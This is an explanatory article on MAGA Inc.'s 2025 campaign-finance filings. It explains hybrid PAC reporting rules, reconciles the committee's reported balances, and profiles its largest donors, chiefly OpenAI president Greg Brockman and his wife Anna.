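# MAGA Inc.'s year-end 2025 campaign-finance filing and its largest donors

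## What MAGA Inc. is and how its finances are reported

MAGA Inc. is a political committee that supports President Donald Trump. It registered with the federal authorities in November 2024, just after Trump won a second term. In a filing that became public on the first two days of 2026, it disclosed about $102 million in receipts for the second half of 2025. More than half came from Greg Brockman, the president of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI; the company that operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com; and the investor Konstantin Sokolov. The committee began 2026 with $304.4 million. American law treats different kinds of political committee differently, and the same donation can appear on different lines of the same form depending on who received it.

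### Unlimited gifts and the rulings of 2010

A traditional political action committee, or PAC, collects money and gives it to candidates. Each contributor may give it at most $5,000 a year, and corporations and labor unions may not give to it from their own funds. A super PAC may not donate to candidates, but it may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. It spends this money on independent expenditures, which are messages that openly urge a vote for or against a candidate and that the committee does not coordinate with any candidate or party. *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026) describes these rules. It is a training text from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which receives and publishes campaign-finance reports and enforces federal campaign-finance law.

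Super PACs exist because of two 2010 court rulings. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent spending by corporations and unions in federal elections. It reasoned that the government may restrict political money to prevent corruption, and that spending a candidate does not control creates no opportunity for a corrupt exchange. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington applied this reasoning to contributions. It concluded that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently, so the government has no grounds for capping them. Both courts left the disclosure rules in place, which is why anyone can look up MAGA Inc.'s donors.

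The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favors tighter limits, argued in *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025) that the close ties between super PACs and politicians cast doubt on the courts' theory of independent spending. The FEC's guidance permits some of these ties. A federal officeholder may attend a super PAC's fundraising event, speak there and appear as the featured guest, but may personally ask each donor for no more than $5,000. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted in its *MEMO* at least four MAGA Inc. "candlelight dinners" at $1 million a plate in the months after the January 2025 inauguration, with Trump as host. Under the guidance, a president may lawfully attend such a dinner but may not ask guests for the $1 million. Officeholders also may not direct how a super PAC spends unlimited money, and Trump's description of MAGA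 Inc.'s funds as "my money" prompted the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the FEC.

Even a super PAC may not accept money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks, or corporations chartered by Congress. Permanent residents of the United States may give, and so may employees of federal contractors if they use their own money. Nobody may give in another person's name.

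### Super PAC or hybrid PAC

News outlets generally call MAGA Inc. a super PAC. *Who funds MAGA INC.?* on PaidForPolitics, a data site that works from FEC filings, uses the more exact term, hybrid PAC.

A hybrid PAC keeps two bank accounts. It may give to candidates from its contribution account, which is subject to the $5,000 limit. Its non-contribution account can take unlimited sums and works like a super PAC. This arrangement stems from *Carey v. FEC*, a lawsuit in which the National Defense PAC sought to operate both kinds of account. The FEC settled in August 2011. That October, the FEC (2011) announced that it would extend the same terms to any PAC without a corporate or union sponsor, provided that the committee kept the accounts separate and split overhead between them in proportion to their activity. The committee may also use the non-contribution account to pay for general voter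 drives and advertisements that refer to a federal candidate.

A committee declares its type when it registers. The FEC's *Registering as a Hybrid PAC* directs hybrid committees to tick box 5(h) on Form 1, the registration form; super PACs tick 5(g). MAGA Inc.'s *Statement of Organization* (2025), an amended registration of July 30, 2025, gives the committee number C00892471, which is the surest way to find the right group in the FEC's database. The best evidence that MAGA Inc. is a hybrid is that it marks its receipts "non-contribution", a label that only a committee with two kinds of account needs. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that litigates over campaign-finance law, found in September 2026 that all of the committee's money was in the non-contribution account. Calling MAGA Inc. a super PAC, as the press does, is therefore not very misleading, because its finances are those of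 a super PAC even though it is legally a hybrid.

### Why the contribution lines read zero

The distinction does matter to anyone who opens one of MAGA Inc.'s reports. PACs file their accounts on Form 3X. The summary page is a simple sum: cash at the start of the period, plus receipts, minus disbursements, equals cash on hand at the close. For the first six months of 2025, MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025) gives

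$23,799,995.95 + $176,908,595.00 − $4,607,652.59 = $196,100,938.36.

The next pages break down receipts and disbursements by numbered line. The schedules that follow list individual entries, with receipts on Schedule A, ordinary payments on Schedule B, and independent expenditures on Schedule E.

MAGA Inc.'s report shows zero for every part of Line 11, which covers contributions from individuals, parties and other committees, so a reader who looked only there would think the committee had no donors. The entire $176.9 million appears on Line 17, "Other Federal Receipts", which the form describes as "Dividends, Interest, etc."

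When the FEC allowed hybrid PACs in 2011, it noticed that Line 11 of Form 3X offered no clear way to tell limited gifts from unlimited ones. It therefore told committees to enter the unlimited gifts on Line 17 and write "Non-Contribution Account" beside each one. Independent expenditures from that account go on Line 24, as usual, but all other payments from it, including office costs, go on Line 29, "Other Disbursements", instead of the usual line for operating expenses. The FEC presented these instructions as a stopgap and said it intended to write new regulations and amend its forms. The version of Form 3X that MAGA Inc. filed in 2025, revised in May 2016, still has no separate line for unlimited gifts.

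MAGA Inc.'s reports follow these instructions closely. The committee reported all $4.6 million of its spending in the first half of 2025 on Line 29 and nothing on Line 24, which means it reported no independent expenditures in those months. Readers looking for totals can use Line 17 for money in and the sum of Lines 24 and 29 for money out.

### The 2024 committee and its successor

The name is also confusing because a different committee, Make America Great Again Inc. (number C00825851), supported Trump's 2024 campaign and was also called MAGA Inc. Neither group could have put "Trump" in its registered name, since federal law forbids committees from using the name of a candidate who has not authorized them. The older group dates from 2022 and was an ordinary super PAC. It had only one kind of money to report, so it did not need the Line 17 workaround. Make America Great Again Inc.'s *Report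 of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024) lists $338.3 million in contributions for the year on Line 11, of which $206 came from donors who gave too little to be listed individually. The committee spent $333.1 million on independent expenditures in 2024 and had $6.9 million left on November 25, about three weeks after the election.

The Brennan Center calls this committee the predecessor of today's MAGA Inc. The paperwork supports that description, since both groups have had the same treasurer, Charles Gantt, and the same address in Beverly, Massachusetts, in care of the firm Bulldog Compliance. But MAGA Inc. lists "none" under affiliated committees on its registration. This has little practical effect, because affiliation mainly means that committees share one contribution limit, and a non-contribution account has no such limit.

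The filings identify MAGA Inc.'s donors more clearly than the people who run it. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump campaign aide, led the 2024 committee and later became a deputy chief of staff in the White House. The present committee's registration names only Gantt, as treasurer and keeper of the records. Form 1, the registration form, has no space for the person who decides which races to enter or which donors to call. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on December 3, 2026, still carries Gantt's signature. A treasurer must by law authorize every payment, monitor incoming gifts, sign the reports and file them on time, and the FEC usually names the treasurer when it brings an enforcement case.

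The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so MAGA Inc. cannot be saving for another Trump campaign. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by Fox News that the group's purpose is to help candidates who back Trump's agenda. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, described Trump as an enormous influence on the 2026 midterms, in both the Republican primaries and the general election. A large fund makes that influence more credible to allies who hope for help and to Republicans who fear a well-financed challenger.

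MAGA Inc.'s fundraising is unusual by past standards. Barack Obama is the only other president since 2010 to serve a term with no prospect of reelection, and super PACs supporting him had raised less than $500,000 by June 2013. Groups supporting Joe Biden raised $57 million in the year after the 2020 election, when he was expected to run again. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) notes that MAGA Inc. collected its money without any public plan for spending it. The midterms explain why Trump would want such a group, but they are a weaker explanation for why people who had never given to Republicans would fund it.

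### When the reports fall due

In a year without a general election, a PAC may choose to file only two reports. The mid-year report covers January through June and is due on July 31. The year-end report covers July through December and is due the following January 31. A donor who gives on July 1 can therefore go unnamed for seven months. MAGA Inc. followed this schedule in 2025, so the guests at its spring dinners did not appear in the public record until the end of July.

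A special election, held to fill a seat vacated between regular elections, can require extra reports. Tennessee held one in 2025 for its 7th Congressional District after Representative Mark Green gave up the seat, with a primary on October 7 and a general election on December 2. The FEC's *Filing Dates for the Tennessee Special Election in the 7th Congressional District* (2025) sets out the timetable. A PAC on the twice-a-year schedule had to file a special report only if it had made previously undisclosed contributions or expenditures in connection with the race by the last day that report covered.

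| Report | Books close | Due | Who owes it among twice-a-year filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-year | June 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 | Every PAC |
| Pre-primary | September 17, 2025 | September 25, 2025 | PACs with new spending on the race by September 17 |
| Pre-general | November 12, 2025 | November 20, 2025 | PACs with new spending on the race by November 12 |
| Post-general | December 22, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | PACs with new spending on the race by December 22 |
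| Year-end | December 31, 2025 | January 31, 2026 | Every PAC |

Because MAGA Inc. spent about $1.7 million to help the Republican candidate, Matt Van Epps, it had to file a post-general report. Each report starts the day after the previous one ended. MAGA Inc.'s previous report ended on June 30, so this one, filed in January, covered July 1 to December 22. It is easy to mistake for the year-end report, which came a month later and covered only the last nine days of December.

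The same timetable happened to put the deadline on New Year's Day, and the FEC does not move due dates for holidays or weekends. Without the Tennessee race, a donor who gave in September 2025 would have remained unnamed until January 31. If MAGA Inc. had begun spending on the race by November 12, the name would have come out on November 20. The committee's choice of when to buy advertisements therefore helped determine when its donors became known.

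PACs file more often in an election year, either quarterly or monthly. MAGA Inc. (2026) filed a report covering only March, which shows that it had moved to the monthly schedule. The report's contribution lines were still at zero. Monthly filers replace their last two reports of the year with one shortly before the general election and one after it. The post-election report for 2026 was due on December 3.

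### What a donor's entry contains

Once a donor's gifts pass $200 in a calendar year, the committee must list them individually on Schedule A. An individual donor's entry gives their full name, mailing address, employer, occupation, the date the committee received the money, the amount, and the donor's running total for the year. MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report, for example, lists two gifts from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, $500,000 on February 3, 2025, and $2.5 million on March 31. It gives his employer as "A16Z", his occupation as "co founder and partner", and his total as $3 million.

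Donors supply their own employer and occupation, and the committee only has to make its "best efforts" to get this information. The FEC's standard requires the committee to ask in the original appeal, ask once more within 30 days if the answer is missing, and amend the report if the answer arrives late. The 2024 committee's report lists "information requested" for both the employer and occupation of a man who gave $15,000.

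Companies disclose less than individual donors do. The entry for the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, which gave $1 million on January 14, 2025, has a name, an address, a date and an amount. A corporation does not have to identify its owners or the executive who approved the gift. If a limited liability company is not taxed as a corporation, however, the committee has to attribute the money to the people behind it. MAGA Inc. listed $2 million from Alpha Foxtrot, LLC with a pointer to a second entry for its sole proprietor. The entry for a $1 million gift from Altria Client Services, part of the tobacco group Altria, is marked "taxed as a corporation" and does not attribute the money to anyone else.

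Form 3X has no field for a donor's meetings with officials, business before the government, or reasons for giving. Evidence linking a gift to a government decision has to come from other records.

The form also identifies only the immediate donor, not where that donor got the money. Securing American Greatness, a nonprofit that supported Trump's 2024 campaign, gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million in 2025, according to the Brennan Center. MAGA Inc. had to name the nonprofit, but the nonprofit does not have to name its own donors. This arrangement is commonly called dark money, and it leaves the original source of one of the largest sums MAGA Inc. received that year unknown.

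## What the January 2026 filing shows

MAGA Inc. reported its 2025 finances in a mid-year report, a January filing and a year-end report. Each opens with the previous one's closing balance, so readers can match a figure in the press to its date. This helps in reading the early 2026 coverage, in which news outlets printed two different balances and disagreed on whether three donors had given more or less than half of the new money.

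### The account for 2025

The committee started 2025 with $23.8 million. It was then less than two months old, so it must have received the money after the 2024 election. NBC News' *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC* (2026) identifies two of the early donors. Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave $1 million in December 2024, and Isabela Herrera, a banker's daughter, gave $2.5 million on New Year's Eve.

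The mid-year report closed on June 30, 2025, with $196.1 million in hand, and the January filing takes up the account on July 1. Schouten (2026), in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, a CNN story on the filing, put receipts up to December 22 at more than $102 million and cash on hand at more than $294 million. Those numbers imply how much the committee spent in the same 25 weeks:

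$196.1 million + $102 million − $294 million ≈ $4.1 million.

About $1.7 million of that went to the special election in Tennessee, which leaves a little over $2 million for everything else.

The table sets out the whole year. Amounts marked "about" are rounded or inferred from the balances on either side.

| Period | Received | Spent | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 1, 2025 | | | $23,799,995.95 |
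| January 1 to June 30 | $176,908,595.00 | $4,607,652.59 | $196,100,938.36 |
| July 1 to December 22 | about $102 million | about $4 million | about $294 million |
| December 23 to 31 | about $10 million | probably very little | $304,395,525.76 |
| All of 2025 | about $289 million | about $8.5 million | $304,395,525.76 |

NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, which draws on records for the full year, puts MAGA Inc.'s 2025 receipts at more than $289 million. This matches the total for the three periods in the table. The committee spent roughly 3% of what it took in that year.

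According to the table, the committee raised about $112 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) and Fox News both reported $102 million for that period, but the January filing they described stops nine days before the end of the year.

### Why both $294 million and $304 million are right

Schouten's story put MAGA Inc.'s reserves at more than $294 million, and NOTUS later put them at more than $304 million. Both figures are correct, because the first is the committee's balance on December 22 and the second is its balance on January 1, 2026.

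MAGA Inc. began 2026 with $304,395,525.76, according to its report for January, which it filed on February 20. Its report for July 2026 gives exactly the same opening balance, so the committee had not revised the figure in the meantime. Singh (2026), in the Reuters story *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, wrote that the group entered the year with almost $300 million, but that was its balance on December 22, about $10 million less than it had at the start of the year.

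The committee took in about $10 million during the nine days between the two balances. Schouten's "more than $294 million" could mean anything up to $295 million, so the increase to $304.4 million was between $9.4 million and $10.4 million. Spending probably reduced the balance very little, since the committee's costs for all of January 2026 were $78,060.75. Subtracting $176.9 million and $102 million from the annual total of $289 million gives a similar figure, $10.1 million.

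Donors probably did not give all of the late-December money. MAGA Inc. earns interest on the $300 million it has in the bank and reports that interest on Line 17 together with gifts. Its January 2026 report lists $576,721.16 in interest from JPMorgan Chase, dated January 30. If the bank also paid December's interest at the end of the month, about half a million dollars of the late-December money was interest, and donors gave roughly $9.5 million.

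In February 2026 the Brennan Center reported that MAGA Inc. had raised $305 million since the 2024 election. That figure is close to the committee's $304.4 million balance, but it counts money raised without subtracting money spent. It is also about $8 million lower than the total in the filings, where the opening balance for 2025 plus the year's receipts comes to about $313 million. The Brennan Center's count was already $1.8 million below the committee's own figures in mid-2025. It may have excluded interest, which is not a donation, but that would probably explain only part of the $8 million gap.

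### Who gave in the last nine days

The year-end report, due on January 31, 2026, should name the late-December donors. The Brennan Center and NOTUS published after that deadline, but neither dates any gift to the last nine days of the year. Their totals rule out late-December gifts from several of the largest donors.

Foris DAX, which operates Crypto.com, gave $10 million in February and $20 million in the period covered by the January filing. Those gifts add up to the $30 million that NOTUS credits to the company for 2025, so it gave nothing after December 22. By the same comparison, neither did Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, whose total stayed at $25 million, or Konstantin Sokolov, whose total stayed at $11 million. The Brennan Center's February figures for two of the biggest donors of early 2025 are also unchanged from the middle of the year. The pipeline company Energy Transfer and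 its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, remain at $25 million, and the investor Jeffrey Yass remains at $16 million.

One possible source is Securing American Greatness, a nonprofit that does not name its donors. It had given MAGA Inc. $13.8 million by the middle of 2025, according to the Brennan Center, and $21.25 million by the end of the year, according to Issue One's *Three previously unknown donors gave $26 million to Trump-aligned dark money group*. The other $7.45 million therefore arrived after June. Some of it could have come in those nine days, but the totals don't show whether it did.

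### A post-election report

The January filing was the post-general report that MAGA Inc. had to submit because of the Tennessee special election. Fox News dated it to Thursday, January 1, and most coverage appeared on Friday.

The filing's July 1 start date also shows roughly when the committee spent on the Tennessee race. If it had spent on the race by November 12, the FEC's calendar would have required a separate pre-general report, and the January filing would have started on November 13. This implies that all of the committee's Tennessee spending came in the three weeks before the December 2 vote. PBS's *Live Results* (2025) reported that this spending had passed $1 million by election night.

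The early filing also affected comparisons with other super PACs, which, as NBC News pointed out, did not have to name their second-half 2025 donors until January 31. For most of January, MAGA Inc.'s December figures could only be compared with its rivals' figures from June, so comparisons made from February onward are fairer.

### Three donors and 55% of the money

Singh wrote that "nearly half" of the $102 million came from three sources and then listed them: $25 million from Brockman, $20 million from Foris DAX and $11 million from Sokolov. Bloomberg Government wrote "more than half". Singh's own amounts add up to $56 million, and

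$56 million ÷ $102 million = 54.9%.

Bloomberg Government was right. Even if the committee had raised nearly $103 million, which "more than $102 million" would allow, the share would still be above 54%. Singh was writing about the period that ended on December 22, but "nearly half" happens to fit the full half-year, because $56 million is just under half of the $112 million the committee raised from July through December.

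| Donor | Amount | Share of the $102 million | As a share of the $304.4 million war chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Foris DAX (Crypto.com) | $20 million | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| Konstantin Sokolov | $11 million | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Together | $56 million | 54.9% | 18.4% |

The last column compares the size of the gifts with the committee's balance on January 1, 2026. It cannot show whose money was still there, because all the gifts went into one pool, from which the committee had already spent several million dollars. The column does show that these donors supplied only part of the fund. They gave most of the new money in the January filing, but their gifts equaled less than a fifth of that balance. The committee already had more than half of it on June 30, 2025.

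Foris DAX's February gift makes it the largest donor for the full year, with a total of $30 million, or about 10% of MAGA Inc.'s 2025 receipts. The Brockmans are next at just under 9%, level with Energy Transfer and Warren.

"Three donors" also depends on counting the Brockmans as one. According to NBC News, the records show $12.5 million from Greg Brockman in September and apparently the same amount from Anna Brockman on the same day. Schouten credited him with the whole $25 million, nearly a quarter of the total. If each spouse counts separately, the three largest donors of the period are Foris DAX and the two Brockmans. Together they gave $45 million, or 44% of the total, which could reasonably be called "nearly half". But Singh's story lists Sokolov as the third donor, so it cannot be based on this calculation.

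### How few people gave it

Fox News counted 25 donations of at least $1 million in the January filing. Three donors gave $5 million each: Stephen Schwarzman, the chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone; Asha Jadeja, a venture capitalist; and Benjamin Landa, who built a large nursing-home business. Together with the $56 million, their gifts bring the total to $71 million from six donors, counting the Brockmans as one, or about 70% of what the committee raised in those 25 weeks. The $1 million donors included the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs and Jared Isaacman, who became the head of NASA in December.

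MAGA Inc. drew on a wider group of donors in the first half of the year. Public Citizen counted more than 70 who gave $1 million or more between January and June, in a press release that Insider NJ published as *Trump’s MAGA Inc. SuperPAC Donor List is Littered with Corporate and Billionaire* (2025). The three largest sources in those months, Energy Transfer and Warren (counted together), Yass, and Securing American Greatness, gave a total of $54.8 million, or 31% of receipts. In the second half, three donors gave nearly the same amount, but it made up 55% of receipts because there were far fewer other large gifts.

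The Brennan Center calculated that 96% of the money MAGA Inc. had raised since the 2024 election came from donors who gave at least $1 million, and 62% from those who gave at least $5 million. The 96% share was unchanged from mid-2025. Donors who gave less than $1 million contributed about $12 million of the $305 million total, less than half of what the Brockmans gave.

Small donors account for very little of the committee's money. In January 2026, it listed $5 million from Foris DAX, $1 million from the trucking executive Matthew Moroun and interest from JPMorgan Chase. The remaining $75 it received that month came from sources too small to list.

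This concentration partly reflects MAGA Inc.'s purpose. Trump has other committees that raise money from ordinary supporters, and a super PAC is the natural place for a gift that would exceed the limits elsewhere. Jordan News' *Donald Trump’s Political War Chest Expands Significantly in 2025* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, says his joint fundraising committee, which collects money for several allied groups at once, took in $26 million in the second half of the year. That committee accounted for one in every eight dollars that passed through WinRed, the main online platform for Republican donations. The 96% figure applies only to MAGA Inc., not to Trump's fundraising as a whole.

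### Earlier presidents and other committees

Presidents' super PACs normally raise little in the year after an election. By the Brennan Center's count, MAGA Inc. took in $198.9 million between the 2024 election and the end of June 2025. That was about six times the $32.5 million that groups supporting Joe Biden had raised at the same point in 2021, and about 80 times the $2.5 million that groups supporting Trump had raised at the same point in his first term. By February 2026, the Brennan Center was comparing $305 million for MAGA Inc. with $57 million for Biden, a little over five to one.

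Super PACs are only part of the outside money around a president. NBC News noted that Building Back Together, a nonprofit that promoted Biden's agenda, took in almost $41 million in 2021 without having to name its donors. Including that money narrows the gap by bringing Biden's total to $98 million, but MAGA Inc. still raised about three times as much. A fair count would also include Trump's nonprofits. One of them, Securing American Greatness, reportedly began 2025 with almost $84 million, and how much it raised after that is unknown. Trump is clearly ahead of earlier presidents, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

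MAGA Inc. also outraised the groups that normally pay for congressional campaigns. NOTUS compared it with the Congressional Leadership Fund, the super PAC aligned with House Republican leaders, which ranked second in large contributions from individuals. That fund raised about $71.3 million in 2025, a quarter of MAGA Inc.'s total. The ranking leaves out money from companies, which matters for groups such as the crypto industry's Fairshake. Politico found that no other super PAC raised even half as much as MAGA Inc. that year.

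The Congressional Leadership Fund, the House Republicans' main super PAC, raised $243 million in the two-year cycle that ended with the 2024 election, according to *Trump super PAC logs $102M in second-half 2025 funding* (2026), an article which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted. The article's wording makes this sound like cash that the fund still held in 2025, but it is the amount raised over the whole cycle. MAGA Inc. therefore raised more in one year without a national election than the fund had raised in two years that included one.

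At the end of 2025, the Republican National Committee held about $95 million, less than a third of MAGA Inc.'s balance. The Democratic National Committee held $14 million and owed more than $17 million.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Amasses $483 Million War Chest to Aid Midterm Chances* (2026) reported that Trump's committees and the Republican National Committee together held $483 million, while the Democratic National Committee, the Democrats' House and Senate committees and their super PACs held $167 million. MAGA Inc. held 63% of the Republican total, and its balance alone was 1.8 times the Democratic total. The comparison favors the Democrats because it includes their congressional committees and super PACs but leaves out the Republican equivalents.

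Money in a super PAC is less useful to a party than these totals suggest. A party committee can coordinate some of its advertising with its candidates, but MAGA Inc. must spend the unlimited contributions it raises independently of them. At the end of 2025, it also did not have to spend any of that money on the midterms.

### What a filing can and cannot establish

A filing is very good evidence of who gave, when and how much. The treasurer certifies that each report is "true, correct and complete" to the best of his knowledge, and federal law penalizes false entries. The arithmetic adds some assurance, because an invented or missing gift of any size would make the next opening balance differ from the bank account's.

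Schedule A records the date the committee received the money, which may be weeks after someone asked the donor for it or the donor promised it. A donor may have promised a gift well before a government decision even if the committee received it just before the decision or just after.

MAGA Inc.'s filings show that Isaacman gave $2 million in 2025, including $1 million in September. The Senate confirmed him as NASA administrator in December, which is in the public record but not in the filings. Neither record includes a reason for his donations or his appointment.

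The timing of the largest gift in the January filing, which came from Brockman, also doesn't establish the donor's motive. Schouten's story mentions an executive order that Trump issued in December 2025, about three months after the gift, to block states from enforcing their own rules on artificial intelligence. Those dates are equally consistent with a donor hoping to influence the policy and one who already liked where it was going. Brockman gave his own account of his motives in a post on X on New Year's Eve, the day before MAGA Inc. filed its report.

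## Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million

Greg Brockman is the president and co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Until September 2025, his largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. By the end of 2025, he and his wife Anna had given $50 million, half to MAGA Inc. and half to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. He has since explained the donations in public several times, and OpenAI has a lot at stake in federal policy.

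### Two gifts of $12.5 million

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*, which draws on FEC records, confirms that each spouse gave half of the MAGA Inc. money. MAGA Inc. could legally have accepted the full amount from either of them. The split may only mean that the money belonged to both, but Anna Brockman may also be a donor in her own right. InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Vanity Fair profile, cites people in the technology industry who describe her as an independent voice in decisions at home and at OpenAI.

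Fortune (2026) doubled the real amount when it wrote that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave MAGA Inc. $25 million. The Brennan Center, which Fortune cited as its source, wrote that the two "together" gave $25 million. A $50 million gift would have been almost half of what MAGA Inc. raised in the period that the January filing covers.

The mistake is easy to make because $50 million is both the couple's combined giving to the two super PACs in 2025 and the amount Leading the Future said they would give it over two years. They paid only the first half of the second amount.

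The jump from $2,700 to $12.5 million is partly due to contribution limits. In 2016, $2,700 was the most anyone could give a candidate for a single election, while super PACs have no limit. But Brockman could have given a large sum to a super PAC in any year since 2010, and he had not done so. NOTUS cites a report in The Information that his giving surprised some people close to him because he had taken little interest in politics.

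The size of the gift is weaker evidence of the strength of Greg Brockman's convictions than it might seem. InternetUA puts the couple's wealth at almost $30 billion, most of it presumably from OpenAI. By that estimate, they gave less than 0.1% of their wealth, the equivalent of about $250 for a household worth $300,000.

Neither spouse appears to have given more money to MAGA Inc. in 2026. PaidForPolitics, whose fundraising totals run to mid-October, names Foris DAX and the casino billionaire Miriam Adelson as the committee's biggest donors. InternetUA's early November summary lists only the 2025 gifts. Either source could have missed a small contribution, but another eight-figure gift would have been hard to overlook.

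### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025, a few weeks before the gift to MAGA Inc. Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million network that would support AI-friendly candidates from both parties. Its position on regulation was close to that of David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy. The super PAC opposes candidates who want stricter AI rules or moratoriums on new data centers, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

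The Brockmans supplied about half of the money that the AI group Leading the Future raised in 2025, compared with just under 9% of MAGA Inc.'s. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future raised $50.3 million that year. Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, and everyone else gave a combined total of about $300,000.

Leading the Future told The New York Times in February 2026 that the couple's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it didn't. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group raised $25 million from January through March, all of it from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. By March 31, the Brockmans' share had fallen to a third of the $75.5 million recorded in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

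Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he and Anna had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only when The New York Times reported it on September 30 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Brockman wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He did not say he had changed his mind about AI policy, although he had said in an interview the month before that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

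### Brockman's explanations

Brockman first explained his political giving on New Year's Eve 2025, just before the January filing became public. In a post on X, he wrote that he and his wife had begun "getting involved politically, including through political contributions". He said they were doing so to support both policies that help American innovation and "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector". Schouten reported that Brockman praised Trump and the administration for engaging directly with the AI community and for a "growth-focused mindset". The post also mentioned a White House dinner for technology leaders, according to Telecomlive's *OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman’s long note on AI progress*.

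Greg Brockman gave WIRED a somewhat different reason in an interview published in February 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, he was spending more on politics because the public was turning against AI, and he saw himself as an apolitical founder who wanted the technology to benefit everyone. Polling supports his claim about public opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey from September 2025, the month of the gift, only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI's effect on society.

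Concern about public opinion of AI explains the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future better than their gift to MAGA Inc. Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, can both pay for advertisements that defend the industry and support sympathetic candidates in either party. MAGA Inc. exists to help candidates who back Trump's agenda, most of which has nothing to do with AI. A donor who cared only about public attitudes to AI would have had little reason to split the money equally between the two.

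WIRED contacted Brockman again after federal agents killed two people in Minnesota in January 2026, during Trump's immigration crackdown there. He did not comment on the deaths but said AI was "a uniting technology" and could be bigger than the country's divisions. InternetUA reports that he has described himself and Anna as single-issue donors focused on AI. That would explain his silence on immigration, but a gift to a president's super PAC supports the president's whole program.

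His views on regulation are also more complicated than his donations suggest. NOTUS reports that he had previously argued for minimal government regulation. By July 2026 he was telling Shontell (2026), in *What it’s like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, that he liked a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an oversight body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brockman said that a regulatory "vacuum slows everyone down". A national body like this would impose real regulation, but it would also suit a company that prefers a single set of rules to different rules in each state.

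### OpenAI's claim that the giving was personal

OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. Its June 1 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), adds that employees who donate speak only for themselves. It describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and says that no outside political group represents the company. The statement does not mention MAGA Inc., but its rule about employees would cover that gift too. When NOTUS asked OpenAI about the donations earlier in the year, a spokesperson pointed to Brockman's post on X.

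The records list Greg and Anna Brockman as the donors, which supports OpenAI on the narrow point of who paid. No other OpenAI executive gave on a similar scale in 2025. Gizmodo found that the largest contributions that year by Sam Altman, the chief executive, were $7,000 and $6,600, both to Democrats. If the company had been organizing its executives' giving, others would probably have made large donations too.

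Readers have had some reason to confuse personal donations by OpenAI's executives with donations by the company. In December 2024, Altman planned to give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund. The Associated Press's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024) called it a personal donation, but Fortune's headline for the same story said OpenAI was giving the money.

OpenAI's claimed distance from Leading the Future is harder to accept in full. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave advice when the super PAC was being set up. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles believe he picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, and that neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who heads the super PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer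 in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later said the "corporate funders all have a say".

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders alone made its decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, but someone inside the operation thought of the couple's money as the company's, which suggests that not everyone involved distinguished between the two. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, went further and accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating the super PAC.

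None of this directly concerns MAGA Inc. The closest link is Lehane's remark to WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

### Federal decisions before and after the gift

OpenAI was already on good terms with the administration when the Brockmans gave. Altman, once a sharp critic of Trump, wrote in January 2025 that he had changed his perspective and expected Trump to be "incredible" for the country in many ways (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman has 'changed his perspective' on Trump*). Earlier that week, he appeared with Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. By November 2025, Fortune (2025) described Greg Brockman as ubiquitous, appearing with Trump in Tokyo and at a White House dinner.

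| Date | Event | Before or after the gift |
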